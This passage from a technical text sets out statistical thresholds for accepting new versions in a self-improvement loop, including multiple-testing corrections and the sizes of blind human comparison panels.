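√(2 · d · log(2/δ) / n), with δ = 0.05 / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · H].

Here t is the generation, p is the number of versions accepted so far, and H is the number of ways those acceptances could be distributed among the earlier generations. The threshold is 2.8 points in the first generation and 4.0 in the fifth if the loop has accepted all four earlier versions. With new tasks in each generation, a measured gain of 2.3 points is enough. Reusing tasks therefore saves 10,400 tasks but makes small improvements harder to confirm.

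**If there are no known answers**, a human panel can compare answers from the current and new versions without knowing which is which. At the same error levels, detecting that people prefer the new version 60% of the time takes about 290 pairs, and detecting a 55% preference takes about 1,170. Disagreement among raters raises these numbers. If the new version is better in 60% of pairs but raters recognise the better answer only 77% of the time, they will prefer the new version in about 55.4% of pairs, and the panel will need about 1,000 comparisons. With a budget of 300 comparisons, the developer could confirm only a large improvement and would have to roll back most smaller ones.
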